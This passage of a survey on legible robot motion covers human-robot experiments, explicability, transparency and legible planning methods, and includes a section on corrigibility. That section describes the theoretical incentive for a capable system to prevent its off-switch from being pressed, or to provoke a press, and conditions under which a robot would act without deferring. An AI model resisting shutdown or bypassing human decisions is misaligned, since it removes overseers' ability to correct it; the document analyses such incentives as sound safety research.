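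The two experiments differ in how well they support the trust region. The first shows that exaggeration beyond a limit of 40 brought no further benefit. Only the follow-up provides evidence of harm, and the researchers designed it after the first experiment had shown none. The value of 40 applies only to this scene, because it depends on the units of the cost function and the positions of the goals. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn the limit from each user, or set it according to how ambiguous the efficient path is. They also suspect that human movement needs a tighter limit, because people have firm expectations of how humans move.

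Liu and colleagues found a similar levelling-off with a different method. When they doubled the weight on legibility in their simulation, people's accuracy in identifying the goal rose only from 96% to 99%, which was not a significant difference. Participants rated the stronger setting as more intuitive (8.35 against 6.70), but their ratings of how well they had collaborated with the robot stayed at about 7. Some said the robot had become too assertive, so exaggeration can become unwelcome even when people still understand what the robot is doing.

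### The tea experiment

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, published by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues in 2015, reported an experiment in which people worked alongside a robot instead of guessing its goal from a video. Eighteen participants prepared tea orders with HERB, the two-armed robot from the founding experiment. HERB fetched one of four coloured cups. Participants had to work out from the arm's movement which cup it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins.

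Each participant did a practice round, then completed the task three times, once with each kind of motion. The predictable motion was an efficient reach, the legible motion was exaggerated, and the functional motion came from a random-search planner. The researchers generated several functional paths and picked the least legible, so the comparison shows how bad functional motion can be, not how bad it usually is.

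Each round had four orders. In the first, the two possible cups were far apart, so even an efficient reach soon revealed the goal. The third order was the best test of legibility because the two remaining cups were close together and farther from the robot. In the second and fourth orders, participants already knew which cup was left.

Coordination time, the main measure, ran from the start of HERB's movement until the participant named the correct cup or reached for the right ingredients. On the third order, it was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. Functional motion was by far the slowest. On the first order, legible and predictable motion did not differ, as the theory implies for an unambiguous scene.

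Much of the time saved disappeared later in the task. On average, the last ingredient reached the tray sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In video recordings, some people who had recognised the cup early then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Still, 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so there was probably a small saving that the researchers' test didn't detect.

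The experiment is good evidence that ambiguity delays people and that exaggeration reduces the delay, but it doesn't show that the pair saved time overall, for two reasons. First, Dragan and colleagues gave all the reaches the same duration so that they could compare reaction times fairly. The longer legible path therefore took HERB no extra time, whereas Liu and colleagues' arm took 12% longer. Second, HERB took longer over its part of an order than participants took over theirs, so recognising the cup sooner could not complete the order sooner, as with the person who has only 2 seconds of work in the earlier example.

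Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion, and it scored significantly higher than predictable motion on questions about which version was fastest, easiest and best. Its ratings also tended to be higher on more detailed scales, such as trust, fluency and the robot's contribution, but those differences were not significant. People felt equally safe with both. They rated functional motion significantly lower than the other two on every scale, though more because they found it hard to coordinate with than because it frightened them. Several saw intentions in its random wandering, and one said the robot had "tricked me".

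Participants also tended to rate the exaggerated reach as more predictable than the efficient one, although legible motion is supposed to surprise people. Some described the exaggerated reach as direct or natural, and one person thought the efficient reach had started towards the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation, meaning that when a movement made the task easier, people decided it was what they would have expected. The task seems to matter, because most of the 16 people in the video follow-up, who had nothing to coordinate, expected the direct reach. An observer who benefits from exaggeration may therefore be less surprised by it than someone who is only watching.

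Dragan and colleagues suggest predictable rather than legible motion when people work close to a robot without having to coordinate with it, since surprising movements could make them uncomfortable. They think functional motion might be enough on a factory floor where people and robots have separate, fixed roles.

### Could people learn the robot's habits instead?

Exaggeration can still help people who are used to a robot's efficient movements, because practice can't remove the ambiguity in those movements. The observer in the worked example already knows exactly how the robot judges efficiency, and is still unsure of the goal halfway along the straight path.

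With practice, though, an observer might learn that a robot always takes the shortest path, and so draw firmer conclusions from small differences in direction, as the observer with the higher rationality coefficient did. The objection therefore has some force if people can learn a robot's movements precisely enough.

In the 2014 study *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how well people learn a robot's motions. 25 people watched videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 positions on a table, with instructions to learn how it moves. Before and after this training, they imagined how HERB would reach in a given situation, watched three different reaches, and picked the one that matched. HERB's actual reach was always among the three.

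Training raised their accuracy from 62% to 77%. They did best, at 84%, on situations they had seen during training, and did not improve on bottle positions left out of the training. The test was also easy, because the three reaches differed by at least 20 cm at the hand or the elbow. An observer may have to notice much smaller differences to read a goal from the start of an efficient reach.

The researchers changed HERB's cost function so that the robot moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, the opposite of what people do when they reach. A new group's accuracy began at 34%, about the level of guessing, and reached only 48% after training. When the options included the more natural reach from the first experiment, slightly more people chose it than chose the kind of reach they had just studied. Accuracy was no higher after 21 videos than after 13, and it was lower after 29.

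These were single sessions with videos, and months of working with a robot might teach people more. The choice of examples may also have limited what people learned. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) interprets the training partly as repetition, which is only the first step in the paper's theory of learning. The next step is contrast, in which learners see examples of a concept alongside non-examples. For a robot, that would mean showing people both movements it would make and movements it would not.

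Familiarity can also change what people expect, which changes the cost function that both legibility and the trust region depend on. Someone who sees exaggerated reaches every day might come to expect them, and a reach could then be both legible and predictable. Dragan and colleagues raised this possibility after the tea experiment but did not test it.

Getting used to a robot may lead people to stand too close to it. In the last part of the familiarisation study, 16 people stood as close to HERB as they could while feeling confident that its reaching arm would not hit them. After watching the training videos, they stood about 19 cm closer on average, and half now stood closer than was safe. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much. The evidence is weak, since the increase in people standing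 too close fell just short of statistical significance.

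## How legibility differs from transparency, explicability and corrigibility

A machine can be legible without being transparent or corrigible. Transparency concerns whether people know how the machine works, and corrigibility concerns whether they can control it. The people who stood too close to HERB had learned something about how its arm moves, but they had gained no control over the arm and still didn't know how its software chose a path. Explicability is more closely related to legibility because it also concerns how behaviour looks to an observer.

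### Explicability

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs might take the least effort for a robot that has trouble moving around, but it would baffle a person who didn't know about that trouble. The person gave the robot its goal, so they don't have to infer it. The plan is inexplicable because it doesn't fit what they think this robot would do.

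A robot can allow for this by choosing the plan with the lowest value of

cost of the plan + α × distance between the plan and the one the person expects

where α sets how much the person's expectations count. The robot's software can calculate the cost, but the expected plan exists only in someone's head. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a model on plans in which people have labelled each action with the task it seems to serve. In their evaluation, a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that people can connect to some task. In one example, a rover that has just picked up a box drives to a neighbouring square and straight back again, and an observer can find no task that explains the return.

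Explicability is close to predictability as Dragan and Srinivasa define it, since both compare behaviour with what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Research on explicability pays more attention to observers who are wrong about the robot. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, describe a robot that takes a detour because its protruding arm might hit a wall. A person who hasn't thought about the arm sees only a needless detour. Planning researchers tend to use "predictability" in a different sense, closer to Fisac and colleagues' t-predictability. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a plan is predictable if the observer sees few possible ways it could continue. If two equally short routes lead to the goal, either would be explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the robot will take.

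An observer of legible behaviour, by contrast, doesn't know the goal at first. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to a robot's quirks, but don't expect the need for legibility to fade in the same way.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, put the two properties on one scale. Their observer allows for "something else", such as a malfunction, alongside several ordinary explanations for what a robot is doing. Explicability is the total probability of the ordinary explanations. Legibility is the share of that probability that goes to the true one, so behaviour can never be more legible than it is explicable. For the paths in the worked example, this gives:

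| Path goes through | Explicability | Legibility halfway |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), the straight path | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| (3, 2) | 0.47 | 0.39 |

A moderate bend gives up a little explicability to gain legibility, while a wide one loses both.

Behaviour can also be explicable without being legible. Sreedharan and colleagues showed 32 people a path that could lead an office robot to either coffee or mail, and 31 others a path that could lead only to coffee. On a seven-point scale of surprise, the groups averaged 2.2 and 1.9, not a significant difference (p = 0.4). People apparently accept a path that fits two goals about as readily as one that fits a single goal, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

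### Transparency

A system is transparent when people can find out how it works or why it made a decision, for example by reading its code, its logs or an explanation it produces. They have to look for this information, and usually need access and technical skill to get it. Legible behaviour shows only what the machine is about to do, but anyone watching can understand it in time to respond.

"Transparency" causes confusion because researchers use it in several ways. Some planning researchers call a plan "transparent" when it reveals its goal, and Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as the same thing as legibility. Similarly, Liu and colleagues use people's ability to name the goal their software had inferred as a measure of transparency. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, transparency covers whether an AI agent can share or protect private information.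 *Agent Properties* lists credibility separately, since an agent may disclose something and not be believed.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they set four minimum requirements:

- The system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
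- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

These requirements are hard to meet because a system can usually achieve more of almost any goal by staying switched on. One response is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, the system has an incentive to prevent the press. If the reward is too high, it has an incentive to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Setting the reward equal to what the system could earn by continuing removes both incentives in their simple example, but none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

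Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, take a different approach, in which the robot tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. These numbers are invented. The three choices then have the following expected values:

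- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the person always decides correctly, because they stop only the harmful action.

If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting at once only if e is below one third. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should wait only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err more often when less is at stake, but there too, the more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes the person can make before waiting stops being worthwhile. They don't think a self-driving car should let a toddler riding alone switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave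 its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. But with two robots, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop found cases in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) where a robot had more reason to hand over the decision as the person became less rational.

Legibility, explicability and transparency all concern what people can learn or expect from a machine, whereas corrigibility concerns how the machine responds to people.

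| | What people get | Who gets it | When | Through what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | The machine's intent | Anyone watching | Early in the action | The behaviour itself |
| Explicability | Behaviour that makes sense to them | An observer who thinks they know the goal | Throughout the plan | The choice of plan |
| Transparency | How the system works or why it made a decision | People with access and skill | Usually before or after the action | Code, logs and explanations |
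| Corrigibility | The power to correct the machine | The people responsible for it | Whenever they intervene | A switch, a command or a push |

### Four test cases

A driverless car that ignores its operator's command to pull over is not corrigible, but it can still be legible. If it approaches a crossing at a steady speed, pedestrians can tell that it will not stop. This legibility is useful because they can then stay on the kerb. Waiting for another driver at a four-way stop does not make a car corrigible, because that driver has priority but no authority to correct the car.

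A robot arm that moves in baffling ways but stops whenever someone presses a button is corrigible but not legible. The button is enough for a simple machine. Soares and colleagues say that problems arise only when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it. Even a stricter standard doesn't require legible movement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) scores a system separately on deference, access to its off switch, truthfulness, caution and usefulness, with the most weight on deference and the least on usefulness. As written, the truthfulness condition requires only that any messages the system sends be true, so a system that sends none satisfies it.

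A third car has public code and complete driving logs. At a four-way stop, it creeps forward to see past a parked van, and other drivers think it is about to go. An engineer could learn the reason from the logs the next day, so the car is transparent. It isn't legible, because the other drivers have only a second or two to decide what to do and can't consult the logs.

In the last case, a neural network controls a car and nobody can explain its decisions, but the car always brakes early and clearly when it is going to yield. This car is legible but not transparent. Pedestrians need to know only whether it will go or wait, and we can check their predictions against what the car does, without finding a goal inside the network. Its engineers, however, can't tell from its past braking whether it will brake early in a new situation.

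### Does legibility help people correct machines?

Neither legibility nor corrigibility guarantees the other, but legibility might still make correction easier. The argument is short:

1. People can correct a mistake only if they notice it in time.
2. A legible machine that has the wrong intent shows it early.
3. So legibility helps people to correct machines.

People could stop a machine's mistakes without noticing them, by stopping the machine every time. Carey and Everitt (2023) make this point in *Human Control*, in an analysis of shutdown that divides control into three parts. The machine is obedient if it shuts down when someone asks. The person is vigilant if they ask whenever stopping the machine looks better, given what they know, than letting it continue. The machine is cautious if people can shut it down without doing harm. A person who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant,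 but gets no use out of the machine. Carey and Everitt observe that someone who knows more about what the machine will do can be vigilant with fewer requests.

Legible behaviour provides some of that knowledge, so it supports vigilance, but it does nothing for obedience or caution. A train driver and a car's operator may both see clearly that the car is about to enter a level crossing, but the operator still needs a working command and a safe place for the car to stop.

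The claim that legible machines show a wrong intent early also holds only if the observer knows what the right intent would be, and it applies only to mistakes of intent. An exaggerated reach will reveal sooner that a robot is going for the wrong cup, but it won't reveal that the robot is going to grip the right cup too hard.

### When exaggeration looks like a fault

An observer may also mistake the exaggeration for an error. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with their office robot, which could move forward, left or right but never backward. Participants learned that coffee and mail were possible goals and that the robot might have other tasks. For one group, the robot moved so far to one side that it could no longer reach the mail. By the usual legibility formula, this is overwhelming evidence that its goal is the coffee. Yet 27 of the 30 participants in this group said it was going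 for neither. In another group, which saw a path closer to what people would expect, 28 of 31 correctly named the coffee.

The researchers had encouraged the "neither" answer by mentioning other tasks and adding a plant and a bin to the scene, but the doubt this created is realistic because real rooms are cluttered and real robots break down. They also compared an ordinary path with an extreme detour, so the result doesn't show how much exaggeration people will accept before they suspect a fault. A supervisor who mistakes a detour for a malfunction may stop a robot that was about to do the right thing.

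Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people may be more forgiving if they know that a robot exaggerates on purpose, but they would then have to work out what the robot is trying to tell them, which is harder than assuming that it moves efficiently.

### The 2025 correction study

The most direct test of the argument found no benefit from legible motion. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. If they thought the arm was about to make a mistake, they could guide it by hand to the right hole.

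Half of the participants had a competent robot, which would succeed in 75% of its attempts if they left it alone, and half had an incompetent one, which would succeed in 25%. In half of the failures the arm was heading for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it was going to miss the holes. The arm moved legibly, along a direct path, or along a misleading path that began towards other holes. Ten people saw each combination of competence and motion.

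The researchers expected people to correct legible motion earlier and to judge more accurately whether it needed correcting, but they found no evidence of either. With the competent robot, people stepped in when 16% of the path remained if the motion was legible and 14% if it was direct. With the incompetent robot, they stepped in when less than 5% remained, for both kinds of motion.

These percentages may explain why legibility made so little difference. Legible motion reveals the goal early, but people waited until the arm had nearly arrived. They had little reason to hurry, because they believed their pay depended on how many attempts succeeded, and a late correction earned as much as an early one. Legibility might matter more where delay is dangerous, as with a moving car. The study could also have missed a moderate effect, because it had only ten people for each combination.

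The robot's competence did seem to affect how well people corrected it. According to the paper, people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's mistakes but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also made needless corrections to 9.8% of the competent robot's good attempts, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust a competent robot more. They suggest that people instead hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

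However, the published figures contradict each other. The incompetent robot was going to fail in 48 of 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they let through about 5 failures and at most 16 successes. Failures should then make up about a quarter of the attempts they let through, but the paper gives 4.1%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%, but the paper gives 7.1%. If the paper swapped the two robots' results, the calculation gives about 9% for the incompetent robot and 4% for the competent one, close to the published 7.1% and 4.1%. People would then have missed more of the competent robot's mistakes, as the researchers predicted. A swap would not affect the comparison between legible and direct motion, which found no effect of legibility.

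### Legible shared autonomy

When a robot helps someone steer, the goal is the user's, and the robot's movement can show its estimate of that goal. Liu and colleagues tested this approach, called legible shared autonomy, with a robot arm. With ordinary assistance, users may keep steering even though the software has correctly inferred their goal, or may not notice a wrong inference until the arm is well off course.

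Their software chooses one small movement at a time. For each candidate, it calculates how likely a user would be to steer that way if they wanted the object the software has guessed, and how likely if they wanted the object most easily confused with that one. The movement's legibility is the logarithm of the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. The software multiplies this by a weight, adds a score for how close the movement brings the arm to the guessed object, and picks the candidate with the highest total. Because it doesn't plan a whole path, it can respond immediately when the user changes direction.

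When the program paused in the simulation, participants also reported whether the software had understood their intention. They said it had in 38% of trials with direct help and 96% with moderately legible help. Together with the lower effort that Liu and colleagues measured on the real arm, this is good evidence that legible motion shows people when they don't need to correct anything.

This study is much weaker evidence about mistakes, because the software seems to have made very few. At the most legible setting, participants said the software had understood them in 99% of trials and correctly identified its guess in 99%, so the guess must almost always have matched what they wanted. The study found a large benefit from legibility when there was almost nothing to correct, but the correction study, in which the software made many mistakes, found no benefit.

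A user's ability to correct a confident wrong guess depends on how the software shares control. The arm's movement is a weighted average of the user's command and the software's. The user's weight starts at 0.6 and can fall to 0.2 as the software grows more confident and the arm gets closer to the guessed object. At 0.2, the arm keeps moving towards the object at 60% of its full speed even if the user steers directly away at full speed. The software also treats the user's steering as evidence about the goal, so its confidence should fall and the user should regain control, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how long this would take.

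### Does an informed person make a machine more willing to wait?

In the off-switch example, the robot does best by waiting if the person decides wrongly less than a third of the time. Anything that helps the person decide well, including legible behaviour, should therefore give the robot more reason to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this reasoning can fail when the person and the robot each know something the other doesn't.

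In their main example, an AI assistant has a piece of code that is supposed to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code will work on. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
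| Computer has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person can't tell which code it has. Their best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The pair can raise the average to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that code can do little harm, and asks only about the newer code. But the person then has no say in half of the cases. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could always wait for approval, and the person could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2.

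Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person without losing anything. In some of their games, however, a better-informed person or a limited channel of communication leads the assistant to leave the decision to the person less often under the best joint plan. The extra information never makes the two worse off on average in these games, because they want the same thing and both act optimally. Legible movement is a limited channel of this kind, because it reveals a goal and little else.

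Nayebi avoids this problem by giving deference much more weight than usefulness, so that the system waits even when acting immediately would be worth more. In the file example, the pair would get 0.75 less on average by waiting, unless the assistant could also tell the person which code it had.

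## Computing legible behaviour for different observers

Dragan and Srinivasa's software makes a reach legible by bending a smooth path a little at a time. A robot that stacks blocks or delivers parcels plans a list of separate actions, so it has no smooth path to bend. Some of those actions may fail, so it also has to choose its actions as it goes. To make them legible, its software has to evaluate each possible action by what an observer would conclude from it.

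### Choosing one action at a time

Engineers often describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the situations the agent can be in (its states), the actions it can take in each, the probability of each outcome, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the solution is the policy that earns the most reward on average.

Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, made the observer part of the process. A state in their legible Markov decision process records both the agent's situation and the probability the observer gives to each possible goal. After every action, the software updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule. It assumes that the observer expects better actions to be exponentially more likely:

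P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then does its best to reach the goal, and β is the rationality coefficient. At every step, the agent loses reward in proportion to how far the observer's belief is from certainty about the true goal, so it does best by making the goal clear early. A forerunner of this idea was the "transparent planning" of MacNally and colleagues (2018). According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, they modelled how an actor's choice of actions changes an observer's beliefs when the two have no other way to communicate.

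Suppose a robot moves one square at a time across an open floor. Its true goal, shelf A, is two squares right and two up. Another possible goal, shelf B, is three squares up. Each move costs 1, β is 1, and the observer initially considers both shelves equally likely to be the goal.

Moving up brings the robot closer to both shelves, while moving right brings it closer only to A. The observer expects a robot heading for A to move up or right first with equal probability, 0.44 each. For a robot heading for B, the probabilities are 0.71 for up and 0.10 for right. If the robot moves right first, the observer's probability that it is heading for A is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If it moves up first, that probability is 0.38.

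| Probability of A after | Up, up, right, right | Right, right, up, up |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Move 2 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Move 3 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Move 4 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Both routes take four moves, so an ordinary planner ranks them equally. A planner that also accounts for the observer's belief sends the robot right first, which lets the observer rule out B soonest without making the route any longer.

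Legible behaviour is often less efficient. In Miura and Zilberstein's example, a robot arranges lettered blocks to spell ARMS, and the observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The efficient first move is to unstack the S, but a robot spelling RAMS would do that too. Under the legible policy, the robot puts the R on the A instead. This makes RAMS harder to spell, so the observer comes to think ARMS is more likely.

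As with arm movements, maximising only legibility can make behaviour arbitrarily bad by other measures. In another of their examples, a car is driving straight through an intersection where an oncoming driver wants to turn left across its path. The first car can speed up to show that it won't yield, but a policy that maximises only legibility might not stop even when the car ahead of it slows down.

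Miura and Zilberstein therefore allow only actions whose expected reward is within a fixed amount, δ, of the best action's. The trust region's limit applies to a whole path, whereas δ limits each step separately, which takes less computation. On the way to shelf A, a step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, one out and one back. Any δ below 2 keeps the robot on a shortest route, but a δ of 2 would allow a wrong step every time, so the number of wasted moves could grow without limit.

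Miura and Zilberstein (2021) generalised the approach to observer-aware Markov decision processes in *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity*. The observer may be trying to infer the agent's abilities as well as its goal, and changing the reward produces explicable or predictable behaviour instead of legible behaviour. Their *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* lets the agent choose messages as well as actions.

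These problems are hard to solve because the software has to plan for every combination of situation and belief, and a belief can take any value between 0 and 1. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) reduces the number of combinations by rounding beliefs to points on a regular grid. *Guess what I'm doing* (2022) proposes PoL-MDP, a formulation that also handles uncertain outcomes but needs less computation. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) applies PoL-MDP to teams, partly because it doesn't assume that every team member is legible.

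An agent may also be following any of several policies. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) adjusts the agent's current policy so that it avoids actions that are also likely under the other policies. The adjustment matters only in states where the policies favour the same actions, because elsewhere the agent's ordinary action already shows which policy it is following.

Most of the examples so far are simulations that use a formula to represent the observer. Zhu, Gabler and Wollherr tested a related method with people, who assembled LEGO with a robot over several rounds. Their software planned only a short way ahead because an exact solution would have taken too much computation. The method still improved the collaboration and helped people when the goal of the task was unclear.

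### Legible plans from ordinary planners

Many planning programs read a task in a standard language called PDDL, which lists the facts that describe a situation and the actions that change them. They return a cheap sequence of actions and take no account of observers. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* gets legible plans out of such programs without changing how they search:

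1. A planner produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal by repeatedly forbidding the plans it has already found.
2. An observer model scores each plan. After every step, it takes each possible goal and divides the cost of the best plan overall by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions so far. A ratio near 1 means that the actions suit the goal. The model turns these ratios into probabilities with an exponential formula, and the plan's score is an average over all its steps.
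3. The software subtracts a penalty, γ times the plan's cost, and keeps the plan with the highest result.

Because the second step uses a ratio, a detour of two actions counts for less in a long plan than in a short one. The method can also miss the most legible plan, since it chooses only among the plans the planner produced.

The observer model can differ from what the robot knows. In one illustration, a scout robot searches a dangerous building while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot picks a route that keeps away from the other rooms on the commander's map, even though this means crossing obstacles that only the robot has detected.

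The evaluation used nine standard types of planning problem, with ten problems of each type and four possible goals in each. The table compares the chosen plan with the most efficient one for four of the types. A legibility of 1.32 means the chosen plan scored 32% higher, and a length of 1.10 means it was 10% longer.

| Type of problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
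|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

In the logistics and blocks problems, loops of actions that achieved nothing else could raise a plan's score. With a small penalty, the logistics plans kept a 43% gain but were 17% longer. The grid problems allowed almost no legibility, however much efficiency was given up. When γ was 0.1, nearly all the gains disappeared.

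The researchers also simulated observers who miss things, by deleting up to 80% of the actions and their details. The unpenalised gain fell from 208% to 15% in logistics, but rose from zero to 16% in a set of intrusion-detection problems. A designer therefore can't assume that a plan chosen for an attentive observer will suit an inattentive one.

All of these figures come from the observer model used to choose the plans, and the evaluation involved no people. A score three times as high doesn't mean that people would guess the goal three times as often.

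### What the observer can see

Suppose someone watches the reach in the earlier worked example from far to the right, at table height. From there, the objects at (1, 4) and (−1, 4) are one behind the other. When the hand swings to the right, it moves towards the viewer, and the image hardly changes. The bent path is clearer than the straight one when seen from above, but this viewer can learn almost nothing from it.

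*SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) describes a remedy that Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa proposed in 2016. The software projects the path and the goals onto a flat image, as the observer would see them, and calculates the usual legibility score there. It can also allow for objects that block the view. If the robot knows where the observer is, it then exaggerates its motion in a direction the observer can see.

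A moving robot may be out of sight for most of its route. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends observer-aware decision processes to this case. In one simulation, a robot crosses an open space towards one of three goals, and the observer can see only one row of squares partway across. The robot knows when it is visible and keeps track of what the observer should believe.

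When its goal is on the left, the robot avoids the nearest visible square because going there would suggest the middle goal. It goes to the leftmost visible square, then steps out of sight and back several times before it continues. Each appearance makes the simulated observer more confident that it is heading for the left goal. When Lepers and colleagues rewarded explicability instead, the robot went through the nearest visible square. That move fits all three goals, so the observer can infer that the robot is behaving normally but not where it is going.

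The legibility reward had to include a penalty for movement. Without it, the robot loses very little by lingering once the observer is almost certain of the goal, and it was hard for the software to find a policy that reliably finished the task. Even with the penalty, the legible robot's total movement penalty was about 15% higher than an efficient robot's for the left goal and about 60% higher for the middle one.

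In another maze, the best route depended on how likely the observer was to notice the robot. The robot took the short route if the observer always noticed it in a visible square, but a longer route with more visible squares if the observer noticed it only half the time.

Lepers and colleagues compared policies by the beliefs of a simulated observer that always attributes the robot's movements to one of the three goals. A real person who saw a robot step in and out of view several times might well conclude that it was broken. Similarly, most people did not believe the office robot was going for coffee when it took an extreme detour.

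### Testing and learning observer models

Comparing ten methods two at a time would take 45 experiments. Wallkotter and colleagues designed their reaches by hand rather than generating them with any of the ten, so they could reuse the same guesses for every method. Anyone with a new formula can now score the same reaches and compare the scores with the guesses.

This approach can reveal faults that wouldn't appear in a method's own best path. All the scores based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn rewards, fell as people's guesses improved. These scores penalise long paths, but a video that shows a longer part of a reach makes the goal easier to guess. The result comes partly from mixing short and long clips, so it doesn't show whether the methods would choose good complete paths.

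The score that best matched people's guesses came from a method by Busch and colleagues. This isn't surprising, because the method uses people's guesses as an input, which also means it takes as much work as running the experiment. Of the scores that don't need people's guesses, the best was one by Bodden and colleagues that measures how directly the hand is moving towards the goal. Wallkotter and colleagues didn't tune any of the methods to their scenes, and some might do better with tuning.

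In the test with three camera angles, the score that Nikolaidis and colleagues calculate from the observer's view changed with the angle. But it matched people's guesses less well than several scores that don't depend on the angle. This is because it is built on Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, which had ranked the two reaches in the wrong order, and correcting the viewpoint doesn't fix the rest of the observer model.

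The same researchers developed SLOT-V to learn the observer model from examples instead. Each example is a path labelled with how often people guessed each goal after watching it. A neural network scores every point on the path for each possible goal, and the software adds up each goal's scores and converts the totals into probabilities. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities resemble the labels.

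The network receives only the hand's position relative to one goal at a time, so it can handle new layouts and different numbers of goals without retraining. But the software adds up the points, so their order has no effect. A lunge toward the wrong object counts the same at the start of a reach as at the end, although it would probably mislead a person more at the start.

Wallkötter and colleagues generated 100,000 simulated paths and labelled them with four existing formulas, rather than people's guesses, to test whether the SLOT-V network could reproduce each formula. It reproduced Dragan and Srinivasa's formula with 94% accuracy on new paths in familiar layouts and 92% in layouts with a new number of objects. For the version that allows for the observer's viewpoint, the figures were 91% and 89%. A rival learning method, T-REX, was less accurate on all four formulas.

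These results show that one network can represent several observer models, but not that it can predict what people think, since the formulas it was trained to reproduce matched people's guesses only moderately. SLOT-V also needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label. An observer model accurate for a particular person would have to learn from far fewer examples.

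### Movement generators with a legibility setting

Since 2024, several groups have produced legible motion with diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the network learns to remove random noise added to example movements. To generate a new movement, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps. Engineers can steer each step by conditioning the network, which means giving it extra information such as the goal.

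Legibility Diffuser (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) steers the movement away from the rival goal, and always aims for the most legible movement it can find. Shi and colleagues built their adjustable generator in four stages:

1. They generated many curved paths to each goal, including direct, exaggerated and misleading ones.
2. They scored each path with a simple observer model, in which a goal becomes more likely the closer the hand is to it than to its rivals. Early points counted most.
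3. They ranked the paths to each goal by score and converted the ranks to labels from −1, the most ambiguous, to 1, the most legible.
4. They trained one network to produce a path from a start, a goal and a label, and a second network to turn the path into robot actions.

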